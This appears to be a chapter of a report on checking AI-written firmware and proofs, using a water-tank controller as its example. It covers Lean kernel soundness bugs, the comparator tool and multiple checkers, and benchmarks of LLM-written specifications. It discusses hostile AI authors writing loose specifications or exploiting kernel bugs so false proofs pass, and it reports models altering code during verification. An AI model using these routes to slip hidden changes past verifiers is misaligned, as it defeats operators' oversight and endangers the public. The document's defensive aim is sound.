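In the best-known test of a verified compiler, researchers checked CompCert and other C compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tried, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code at some point. CompCert's wrong-code errors were in unverified code near the front of the compiler, and its main developer responded by extending the proof. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time.

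Monniaux and Boulmé looked at where bugs have turned up in CompCert since then. None was in the verified parts. Most were in the last step, which expands and prints the assembly instructions. In one version, the printer wrote "and" where the proved code had "nand", which gives the opposite result. Another bug, in copying blocks of memory, led to wrong code on four types of processor, with no warning.

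A subtler group of mistakes was in CompCert's model of the processor, which listed certain registers as untouched by operations that actually overwrote them. The compiler apparently never kept anything important in those registers, so the mistakes caused no harm. But a developer could have added an optimisation that stored important values in them, fully proved it correct against the model, and shipped a compiler that produced wrong code.

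seL4's record is similar. The project reports no functional correctness defect in the verified code since it completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period it found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and assumptions about hardware and compilers. The developers still run hundreds of tests on every change, partly to check that the specification describes what they meant.

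*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that run across several computers, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. According to a passage quoted in a mailing-list message, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Faria, 2017), the team spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the proved protocols and found none. All the bugs were in the specifications, the helper tools, or the thin layer of code connecting the verified part to the rest of the machine.

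An MIT course now uses the study. The course's lecture notes, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, add that a specification can guarantee too much as well as too little. They recommend testing specifications and fuzzing the interfaces between verified and unverified code. In the tank's controller, one such interface is where the firmware passes the level reading to the control logic.

All these mistakes were accidental. They are still good evidence about where proofs leave room, and a deliberate change would need the same room.

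### Verifying PLC programs

Control logic is better suited to formal verification than most software. It runs in short scans and works with a fixed set of stored values, so a program called a model checker can, in principle, explore every state it could reach. The engineer supplies the control program and the rule it must obey, and nobody has to invent an invariant.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, develops PLCverif, a tool that translates Siemens PLC programs into a mathematical model and runs existing model checkers on it. CERN engineers have used it to check control and safety programs for the laboratory's own equipment, and have found errors.

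When a rule fails, a model checker returns a counterexample. For the tank program with $X > H$ in place of $X \ge H$, the counterexample would be a state in which the flag is clear, the reading is exactly H and the pump is running. An engineer who has never written a proof can replay this in a simulator and see the problem, which probably matters more for adoption than any theorem.

The difficulty is the number of possible states, which doubles with every stored bit, so 20 independent 16-bit timers alone give $2^{320}$. The tools therefore begin by discarding whatever can't affect the rule, but if too much is left, they run out of time without an answer. Some model checkers reduce the work by checking only a fixed number of scans from the start. This is a sensible way to look for mistakes but a poor way to look for hidden changes. At 10 milliseconds a scan, a change that waits for a million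 scans takes effect in less than three hours, and a check of the first thousand scans would miss it.

This kind of result covers the control logic as the engineer wrote it, but not the compiled code or the firmware underneath, which are outside the model. The tank's patch changes only firmware, so an earlier proof about the control logic would remain valid even while the patched firmware fed that logic false readings.

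### How well AI writes verified code

Until recently, the main objection to formal verification was its cost, because experts had to write the specifications and proofs by hand, and the proofs were often longer than the programs. AI systems now do a good part of that work, and in 2026 several groups measured how well they do it. Most of the models tested are no longer current, so the scores probably understate what AI can do today.

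*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to firmware because it covers C code. VeriFast is a verifier that needs source code annotated with a contract (what a function requires and guarantees) and many hints for the proof. The team took 303 functions from 60 programs and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o supply the missing annotations. VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the 2,727 results. Gemini did best, with 39.7% accepted. The models did better with a detailed formal contract (39.9%) than with a description in English (24.6%).

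In a sample of failures, 94% of the errors came from poor knowledge of VeriFast and its method of reasoning about memory, rather than from faulty logic in general. Newer models or better documentation could well fix these gaps in knowledge.

A vendor should worry more that the models, which were allowed to edit the program while trying to verify it, changed what it did in 9.0% of the results. More than half of those versions no longer compiled, which is easy to notice. But 102 contained small edits such as an added or deleted "if", and only a single "if" stops the pump at H. The vendor therefore has to confirm that the verifier accepted the same program the engineers reviewed, which it can do by comparing hashes if the annotations are kept separate from the code.

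The study's own example, a function that adds a value to the end of a list, shows that acceptance can guarantee little about what code does. The function has 16 lines of program and 34 lines of proof hints and definitions. Its contract requires a list that doesn't loop back on itself and guarantees only that the resulting list doesn't either. A function that returned the old list unchanged would also satisfy this contract.

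### Accepted by the verifier, but too weak

A contract has a precondition $P$, which describes the inputs the function will accept, and a postcondition $Q$, which describes the result. The verifier checks that whenever the input satisfies $P$, the result satisfies $Q$. It cannot check whether $P$ and $Q$ are what the operator wanted.

For the tank, let $Q$ be the rule that the pump is off when $X \ge H$, and let $P$ be $X < H$. The verifier will accept any program, including one that never stops the pump, because the contract covers only readings to which the rule does not apply. $P$ and $Q$ each look reasonable on their own. The fault is obvious only when a reviewer compares them, and in real firmware they may refer to definitions in several files.

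*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI-written contracts are inadequate. It used 762 tasks for Verus, a verifier for the Rust language. Most of the tasks came from a benchmark for "vericoding", in which AI writes code together with a proof that the code meets a formal specification. Five models, including GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and two from DeepSeek, produced 13,716 programs with contracts and proofs, and Verus accepted 52% of them.

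The team then ran three further checks on the accepted programs. They looked for contracts that rule out nothing, tested each contract on results known to be right or wrong, and compared it logically with a reference contract. Only 42.3% passed all three. The rest aren't all faulty, because a failed comparison may just mean that Verus couldn't find the proof. By the study's counts, about a quarter of the accepted programs showed firm evidence of a fault.

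One accepted contract was for a function that picks the shortest list from a collection. It required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the answer [9] would satisfy the contract.

Acceptance rates also turned out to be a poor way to choose between models. On the same tasks, DeepSeek's reasoning model got 24 percentage points more programs past Verus than Llama did, with no clear difference in how many contracts were right. A vendor who picked the model with the best pass rate might just get more programs verified against wrong contracts.

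The human-written reference contracts also appeared to contain errors. The team picked out 61 that looked suspicious and judged 36 of them probably defective. When they repaired one, 10 of the 11 AI-written contracts that had differed from it were equivalent to the corrected version.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores. Six models wrote specifications in Rocq for 164 small programming problems. A specification passed if a model could prove that it allowed the known correct results and could not prove that it allowed any of ten wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 28.05% and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 1.22%.

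These low scores reflect the models' ability to write proofs more than their ability to write specifications. When the team put its own expert-written specifications through the first half of the procedure, the best model completed the proofs for only 30.49% of them. By this measure, 28% isn't far from what a careful human would have scored.

### When one AI writes both

If an AI system writes both the specification and the code, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, as happened with the misread sensor in the study by Kim and colleagues.

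*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. Each model wrote a formal specification from a requirement in English, then wrote code to pass a verifier's check against that specification. The researchers separately checked the specification against a list of obligations that the model never saw. On average, 71% of the programs verified, but only 44% verified and also covered the whole requirement.

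C was the hardest language. Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest of the four, got 73 of 100 C programs past the verifier, but only 30 of those had a complete specification. When the researchers gave it human-written specifications, 87 passed. By this measure, the model is much better at writing code that meets a good specification than at writing the specification itself.

Letting a model revise its code after each rejection did little to close the gap between passing the verifier and meeting the full requirement. For DeepSeek V3.2 in C, these repairs raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60, but the number that also met the full requirement rose only from 8 to 11. Asking Kimi-K2.7-Code for more thorough specifications in Rust raised the average share of obligations covered from 70% to 76%, but the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60. Fuller specifications are harder to satisfy,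 so a developer who rewards a model for passing the verifier also rewards it for writing weaker ones.

All of this can happen without a hostile author, but a hostile one would have an even easier time. It could write a specification just loose enough to allow the hidden change, then produce a valid proof that the code meets it, which the checker would be right to accept.

The remedy is to have someone other than the AI system write the specification, preferably before the system sees the job. For the tank, that person is the engineer who knows what should happen at H, and the rules she needs are short. She can skip the proof hints, but she has to read the contract and every definition it uses, because a harmless-looking definition of "level" or "off" can make a rule meaningless.

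She can also test her specification by giving the verifier deliberately wrong programs, such as one that stops the pump a centimetre late, one that never starts it and one that lets a message change H. If the verifier accepts any of them, the specification is missing a rule. In an experiment of this kind, Wang and colleagues deleted one guarantee at a time from sound Verus contracts and tested each weakened contract against a set of wrong results. For 58 of the 224 weakened contracts, none of the wrong results exposed the missing guarantee.

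## Checking proofs written by an untrusted author

Once the engineer has written the rules for the tank, someone has to prove that the patched firmware obeys them. It is probably cheapest to have the AI system that wrote the patch write the proof too, and she can use its proof without trusting the system. A proof assistant passes every proof to its proof kernel, the small part of the program that accepts or rejects proofs, and the kernel applies the same checks whoever wrote the proof.

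### How a kernel checks a proof

Written out for a kernel, the earlier proof that the tank's pump stops at H takes five lines:

1. The reading is at or above H. (Assumption)
2. If the reading is at or above H, the program sets the flag. (Definition of the program)
3. The program sets the flag. (From 1 and 2)
4. If the program sets the flag, the pump command is off. (Definition of the program)
5. The pump command is off. (From 3 and 4)

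The kernel needs only one rule of logic here, that "B" follows from "A" and "if A, then B". It uses that rule to check lines 3 and 5, and it compares lines 2 and 4 with the program's definition. If a hidden branch left the flag clear at H, line 2 would not match the definition and the kernel would reject the proof. Real proofs can have millions of steps, but the kernel checks each one in the same mechanical way. It ignores comments, so a plausible comment that could mislead a human reviewer has no effect on the check.

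Proof assistants differ in whether they keep a proof after checking it. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, describes a design about fifty years old in which the rest of the proof assistant can create a theorem only by calling the kernel's rules, so the program can discard the proof. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that several AI companies use for large proofs, keeps the whole proof as data. This takes a lot of memory, but a user who distrusts Lean's kernel can check the stored proof with a kernel that somebody else wrote.

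### What the user has to trust

An engineer who relies on an accepted proof trusts the statement it proves, the proof checker's kernel, the software around the kernel, and the compiler and runtime underneath.

A kernel will accept a valid proof of a badly written rule, as the weak contracts in the Verus study showed. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) got a deliberately misleading version of a famous conjecture about prime numbers past six kernel checks. Long definitions make such faults harder to see. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging AI-written Lean proofs, describes an algebra theorem whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The guide's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions.

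The software around the kernel is a risk because a Lean proof can contain programs that run while Lean builds it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that building a library from a determined attacker can compromise the user's computer, after which no check run on that computer can be trusted.

The kernel is also a compiled program that depends on a runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for every Lean program. According to The Lean Language Reference's release notes for *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), a memory fault in the runtime could make the official kernel accept a proof of a false statement on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory. The same release required a newer version of Lean's library for arithmetic on large numbers, because older versions gave wrong results in rare cases. Separately written kernels that used neither component did not have these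 problems.

Lean users can also choose to trust the compiler, letting compiled code do a long calculation and accepting its answer as part of a proof. The security company Trail of Bits found a text-handling function that gave one result in Lean's logic and another when compiled. Its paper *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how this contradiction could be used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault. Lean can list the assumptions behind any proof, and this proof's list included an extra one for the compiled calculation, which would have warned a careful user. Lean's developers fixed the memory fault behind the problem within about three hours and the remaining mismatch within five days.

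### Comparator

Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs, whose authors may make mistakes, from malicious ones, whose authors try to mislead the user. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a classification for safety purposes and doesn't accuse any particular model. For proofs in this group it recommends a tool called comparator, which works in four steps:

1. The user writes the statement in a trusted file, called the challenge, and leaves the proof blank.
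2. Comparator builds the author's proof in a sandbox, an area closed off from the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the finished proof as plain data, which can't run any code.
4. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the exported proof is for exactly the statement in the challenge and uses only permitted axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof). One or more kernels then check every step.

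For the tank, the engineer would write the challenge, including the rule about H, and the AI system would supply everything else. If the AI system proved an easier rule instead, comparator would detect that the statements differ.

A pass can still be trusted only if Lean's logic is sound, comparator and its sandbox work correctly, the engineer wrote the right statement, and no set of bugs lets a false proof past every kernel used. When comparator runs only Lean's own kernel, one bug is enough to let a false proof through. The second kernel is switched off in the sample settings on comparator's page at Reservoir, Lean's package index.

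### Kernel bugs in Rocq and Lean

In March 2026 a researcher using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant that checks CompCert's proof. The bugs made it possible to prove a false statement. A single such proof ruins the guarantee, because any statement follows from a contradiction, including the statement that a given program always stops the pump at H. The bugs give little reason to doubt CompCert itself, since a proof written in good faith is unlikely to depend on one.

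On July 22, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running a program in the same process as the kernel. Comparator prevents this by checking the exported data separately, so its users were safe.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture, which mathematicians have believed for nearly a century, is that a number will always reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean detected no gaps in Kumar's proof, but the proof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the failure to a missing check in how Lean's kernel handled certain type definitions. De Moura, who leads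 Lean's development, describes this as a programming mistake rather than a fault in Lean's logic.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a plain falsehood and reported it on July 28. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released a new version the same day. The release notes, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), acknowledge that the bug could also get past comparator. This bug was more serious than the previous week's, because a user who followed the recommended procedure with Lean's kernel alone would have accepted the false proof.

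People found more bugs once they searched for them. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The August 10 release notes, *Lean 4.33.0* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), list five definite soundness bugs, which could let the kernel accept a false statement. Two of them, including the one behind the Collatz case, affected comparator users who relied only on Lean's kernel. The August 21 release fixed two more soundness bugs in the kernel, one of which an OpenAI agent had used to produce two different false proofs.

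### Why several checkers help

Kumar's disproof also passed nanoda, a second kernel for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another language, Rust. Nanoda did not share Lean's bug, because it made the check that Lean's kernel had left out. But Kumar had used a week-old copy of nanoda with an unrelated flaw, and the disproof exploited both flaws at once. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda flaw and its developer had fixed it, so the current version would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

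An honest author's mistake gets past two kernels only if both miss it. A hostile author has more freedom because he can combine a flaw in one kernel with a different flaw in the other, but he still needs a usable flaw in each. If he had a 1 in 10 chance of knowing such a flaw in any given kernel, and these chances were independent, he would have a 1 in 100 chance of getting past two kernels and a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past four.

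The chances are not really independent. Lean4lean, a third kernel, also had the July bug, because Mario Carneiro had based that part on the official kernel. The same AI system can also search every kernel for flaws, much as one model may have written both compilers in diverse double-compiling. But the August bugs show that one kernel can catch false proofs that another misses. One false proof got past both Lean and nanoda, but the developers believe lean4lean would have rejected it. Nanoda rejected both proofs that the OpenAI agent had built on the other bug, and it also caught all the kernel mistakes that Selsam's search had found by August 1.

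Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote on July 30 that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. He compared stored proofs to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first one. The August results show that a second kernel can reject false proofs that the first accepts. This weakens his criticism but doesn't quite answer it, because people looking for bugs had constructed those proofs and nobody had submitted them as genuine work.

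### Checkers that come with proofs

Besides fixing each bug, the developers added the July exploit to the Kernel Arena, which publicly tests different kernels on the same difficult cases, and made the kernel recheck more of its own intermediate results. An online version of comparator now runs nanoda by default. The Arena contained 36 checkers by December (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, thought the real solution was a kernel with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. He supervised Claude models as they wrote one, called con-leche, together with its proof. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that the proof shows everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. If set theory is free of contradictions, con-leche can't accept a proof of a falsehood. The result rules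 out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm and addresses the worry that Lean's logic itself might be unsound.

Con-leche is written in Lean, so it still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. To reduce this dependence, Breitner used AI to translate it into a Rust version called con-ron, and another tool to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. A false proof would probably have to exploit a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime to get past con-leche, and the same fault is very unlikely to exist in Rust's. DDC uses a second compiler for the same reason.

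This is partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. If a hostile model had written that proof, it could have exploited a bug in the official kernel to certify a bad checker. Checking the proof with other kernels makes this harder, and human reviewers can read the short statement of what it proves.

Since October, Lean has come with the proof checkers con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean. One command runs them all, along with the official kernel and a version of it hardened against memory faults. Con-leche can check Lean's main mathematics library, Mathlib, in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. However, de Moura expects the present method to become impractical for the largest projects, some of which already exceed 50 million lines.

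### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The biggest public test of these tools came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. No one could have read it in a day, but by the next afternoon the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified it as correct.

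The certification covered the four questions that Xena had proposed a week earlier for AI-written proofs. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib before the proof appeared. Dozens of people compiled the files and got the same exported proof, so the build was in effect reproducible. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the export was the one in Mathlib. Several kernels, written in different programming languages, then accepted the export. Because the export was plain data, it could not run any malicious code from the original files.

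*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks as they finished. The exported proof was more than 61 GB. Nanoda accepted it after almost 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took three minutes and 15 seconds on 64. Lean4lean checked the files one by one and accepted all of them, although five passed only after Sutherland raised its step limit.

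The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with the current version of Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche supported it. Users have to distinguish a checker that can't handle a proof from one that rejects it, particularly if a hostile author might use unusual definitions to prevent the strictest checker from checking the proof.

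Sutherland also compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte. This ruled out tampering with the library to change what the theorem meant. Rubinstein repeated the main checks on separate computers at the University of Waterloo and got the same results (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The proof is correct, but a stricter test of how to check a hostile author's proof would avoid some of the overlap between author and checker. Claude helped write the proof, wrote con-leche, and ran the checks for both Sutherland and Rubinstein. The certification did not depend on Claude alone, because Nanoda and lean4lean have other authors and dozens of people had compiled the files themselves. Still, a vendor using one company's model to write a firmware proof should have somebody else run the checkers.

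Checking the tank's proof would be a much smaller job for a kernel, and con-leche took only minutes on 17 million lines. It would be harder to gain the same confidence in the statement of the tank's theorem as in that of the Riemann hypothesis, which takes two lines in Lean and which specialists all over the world know how to state correctly. Only the vendor's engineers and a few people at the waterworks might ever read the definitions behind the tank's rules.

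### lean-zip

A correct proof can still leave important parts of a program unproved. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of zlib, the widely used compression library, and proved properties of it. One of their main theorems is

$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d)) = d$$

for any data $d$ smaller than one gigabyte. Compressing a file and then decompressing it therefore gives back the original file exactly.

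*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes a test in which Claude fuzzed a verified program. The theorems and documentation were first removed so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Over about 19 hours, sixteen fuzzers ran the program almost 106 million times and found no memory faults in the verified code.

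They did find two faults elsewhere. One was in the code that reads archive headers. It used a size given in the file without checking it against the file's real size, so a small malformed archive could make the program run out of memory and crash. The other was a memory fault in Lean's runtime, which affected every version of Lean up to then. Neither fault contradicted a theorem, because the proofs did not cover the archive reader and assumed the runtime was correct.

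In the tank example, the archive reader corresponds to the code that handles incoming network messages, which is the code the AI system patched. A vendor could truthfully advertise verified control code even if that component had no proof. The runtime fault would matter on the controller itself only if the vendor wrote the firmware in Lean. If the vendor used Lean only to prove things about C code, Lean's runtime would run only on the engineer's computer, where a fault could affect the checking but not the pump.

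### Hostile authors and the design of proof assistants

A LessWrong post, *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, disputes the assumption that formally verified work must be good. The history of Lean's kernel gives the title some support. Breitner recalls that people found very few serious bugs in the kernel for many years, then a burst of them in 2026, when AI models became good at searching for them. The small number found earlier was evidence that honest users seldom ran into kernel bugs, but much weaker evidence that a determined author couldn't find one.

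Paulson blames the size of the kernels. Lean and Rocq build complicated features, such as recursive definitions, into the kernel. Other systems derive them from a few basic axioms outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction. These derivations take a lot of tedious work, but they leave much less code to trust. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness, and mentions Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs.

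Lean's developers reply that they already designed it for untrusted authors. After the Collatz case, some users wanted to restrict the programs that a proof can contain, so that nobody could express such an attack. de Moura called this misguided, because an attacker could bypass any such restriction by writing the proof data directly. The kernel itself has to reject bad proofs from any source. It failed to do so in July, but the developers could repair it without changing the design. Other kernels could also check the result, because Lean stores the proofs that Paulson considers a needless burden.

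The design looks sounder than the programs that implemented it in early 2026, though those programs have since improved considerably. Nobody seems to have documented an AI system trying, on its own initiative, to get a kernel to accept a false proof. Breitner has seen agents try to exploit bugs in Lean only when explicitly asked to. That is reassuring about today's models, but a hostile model would have good reason to hide any bug it found.

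Stored proofs offer some protection even then. If the waterworks keeps the exported proof for the tank's patch, it can recheck it with every new kernel for as long as the controller is in service. A proof that passed in 2026 because of an unknown kernel bug might fail in 2027, although by then the patched firmware would have been controlling the pump for a year.

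## What operators can require and check in practice

A waterworks usually can't rebuild or read the tank's patch, or prove anything about it, because the vendor keeps the source code. The waterworks has a signed firmware file, no build environment, and perhaps one or two chances a year to stop the plant and install the file. It can run a few checks itself, but for the rest it depends on the vendor or an outside body with access to the source code. It also needs equipment that keeps the tank safe even if every check misses a hidden change.

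### Who can run which checks

If the waterworks has only the file, it can check the signature and compare the file's hash with one it gets from the vendor through a separate channel. It can also ask other waterworks with the same controller for their hashes. If two customers have different files under one version number, the vendor has to explain the difference. If all the hashes match, nobody has singled out one of these customers with an altered file.

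The waterworks can also load the patch onto a spare controller, feed it simulated level readings and watch the pump command. Like other tests, this is better at finding honest mistakes than hidden changes. If the controller supports attestation, it can report whether it started the approved file. The waterworks can often check its control logic more thoroughly than the firmware because it has the source code. It can have somebody review that code and run a model checker on it, even if the vendor keeps details of the firmware secret.

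The vendor can do much more. It can rebuild the patch on a system that the AI agent can't reach, test its compiler by diverse double-compiling, and have a second person compare the patch with the original request. A contract can require the vendor to do all this and keep the agent's logs. But the waterworks still has to take the vendor's word for the results, and if the vendor's own tools wrongly show that every check passed, the vendor will report that in good faith.

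An outside laboratory or a regulator that has the source code and the build environment can repeat the vendor's checks. It can then publish the hash of the version it examined, and each customer only has to compare that hash with the hash of the file on its memory card. A government can demand this, but a single waterworks is probably too small to do so.

### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* describes how Britain checked telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which became a prominent supplier there after winning work on BT's network upgrade in 2004. In November 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, where staff with the same security clearance as intelligence officers examined its products for weaknesses. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but the centre's first obligation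 was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. From 2014 a GCHQ executive chaired the centre's oversight board, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy.

Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year and found no major concerns. But the auditors pointed out that the head of Huawei's British company decided the bonus of the centre's director. The HCSEC Oversight Board recorded this in 2016 and accepted it as a reasonable risk.

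The centre's staff reviewed source code, so they needed to know that British networks were running software built from that code. The board called this binary equivalence. It is a slightly looser standard than a reproducible build, because the rebuilt executable must be equivalent to Huawei's release but not necessarily identical.

The centre first tried to show it in 2011 and failed. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) later explained that the Huawei team supplying the source code had been extracting only the part for features British operators had bought. In 2016 the board still thought the work showed promise, and the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated. By the end of 2017 Huawei had delivered the code again in full. Every new package contained more code than before, so the reviewers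 had been working from incomplete source for years.

The complete code also showed that Huawei couldn't reliably build the same product twice with the same result. Its engineers and the centre worked on four products from different product lines and, by the 2018 report, had made the build of one repeatable. The HCSEC Oversight Board expected all products to follow by mid-2020 and wrote that it could offer "only limited assurance" until then.

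A year later no British operator had been able to install that one version, because it had dependencies that their networks couldn't meet. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reported the centre's findings that Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, some tools could give different results from the same source code, and components with the same version number had different contents. The centre and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that dealt with Huawei, agreed that redesigning the build process from scratch would be better than continuing to match products one at a time.

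The matching continued anyway, and by the 2020 report the centre had verified eight product builds, nine years after its first attempt. Huawei had also promised binary equivalence for all carrier products sold in Britain from December 2020. The board was not convinced that this would last, because each match was still a special project rather than a normal result of Huawei's build process. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* again counted eight builds for the year and found progress in line with expectations, but no overall improvement in software quality. The government then stopped publishing the reports, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. There seems to be no public record of whether Huawei kept its promise.

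By then the centre had less new equipment to examine. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products, because new US trade rules threatened its ability to vouch for them. The government also decided to remove Huawei from British 5G networks by 2027.

The board's 2019 report states that linking source code to an executable provides no assurance about engineering quality or security. The centre relied on examining the products for that assurance, and in 2018 it reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

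One of Huawei's security patches closely resembles the tank's. In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in the code that Huawei's fixed-line equipment uses to handle messages from users. Huawei fixed them on time, but the patch also added a command nobody had asked for, which switched off a set of further protections. The NCSC blamed poor engineering.

John Gilmore, a veteran internet campaigner, read the 2019 report and wrote in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure* (2020) that Huawei's problems were typical of the whole industry. If he is right, many PLC vendors would also struggle to rebuild their firmware on request, so a buyer should find out whether a vendor can do this before signing the contract.

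The centre's work was slow and expensive. In 2018 it completed 39 product evaluations, about one for each of the 38 staff it had at the end of that year. A pump controller is much simpler than a mobile base station, and AI reviewers have since made part of the work far cheaper, but few waterworks could pay for even a small version of the centre. One laboratory could serve hundreds of waterworks if they all ran the same firmware. Huawei made it difficult to share work in this way. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators, and the patches that separated the versions were extremely large.

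A group of utilities could avoid most of these problems by setting conditions before it buys. The vendor would give the laboratory the complete source code and build environment, and the laboratory would have to rebuild the firmware before anyone paid for it. All customers would receive the same version, and a security patch would change only what the repair required. For AI-written code, the group could also require the vendor to disclose which model wrote each patch and which one reviewed it, because the laboratory might otherwise review a patch with the model that wrote it.

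### What rules and guidance require

Most official requirements address a file's origin rather than correspondence or acceptability, which are harder to verify. Verifying origin means showing that the file came from its supplier and that nobody altered it on the way, and a valid signature is normally enough for this.

The North American power grid has some of the most specific rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them and the US energy regulator, FERC, approves them. They don't apply to waterworks, but the vendor of the tank's PLC may well sell the same model for use in substations. Under the current wording, given in NERC's *CIP-010-4 Summary of Changes* (2020), a utility must verify the identity of the software's source and the integrity of what it obtained from that source before changing the software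 on a covered system. Barragan's *Supply Chain Considerations* explains that this covers firmware, open-source software and security patches. Ferris's *Software Integrity* (2024) gives hashes and digital signatures as examples of how to comply.

NERC's *Software Integrity & Authenticity* defines software as having integrity if nobody has modified it since it left its original source. The requirement therefore covers only origin, and it doesn't mention AI-written code. Barragan writes that supply chains are a priority for compliance monitoring in 2026 largely because of concerns about malicious software insertion. Yet a SolarWinds customer who checked the signature on the altered update would have met the NERC requirement.

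The requirement also applies only "when the method to do so is available" from the software's source. If a vendor publishes neither hashes nor signatures, its customers have no duty to check them. Brooks (2026), in *NAESB 1b language supporting NERC CIP R1 1.6*, proposes a contract clause that would require suppliers to provide a method. Brooks represents a security company, but the proposal makes sense regardless. The clause would be harder to apply to open-source software, which has no vendor (Alrich, 2020).

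Stricter rules may be coming. FERC's *Order No. 912* (2025) requires NERC to submit, by March 2027, new or modified standards that close gaps in supply-chain security. Separately, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised CIP standards in March 2026, which mainly deal with virtual machines. These take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

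IEC 62443, the international series of standards for industrial control system security, goes somewhat further. Part 4-2, from 2019, lists what a device must be able to do, including check that an update is authentic and unaltered, which again concerns origin. Part 4-1, from 2018, covers product development and requires the vendor to write down security requirements, review its code and use testers with some independence from the developers. These requirements address part of acceptability, but the vendor does the checking, and a certificate for its development process doesn't show that any particular patch is acceptable. Neither part requires a build that outsiders can reproduce. Both appeared before AI systems wrote this kind of software, so they leave open whether one AI model can count as an independent tester of another's code.

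The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of almost all products with digital components. It entered into force in December 2024. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties apply from December 11, 2027. Products already on the market by then are largely exempt unless the manufacturer substantially changes them, so many installed PLCs will remain so for years.

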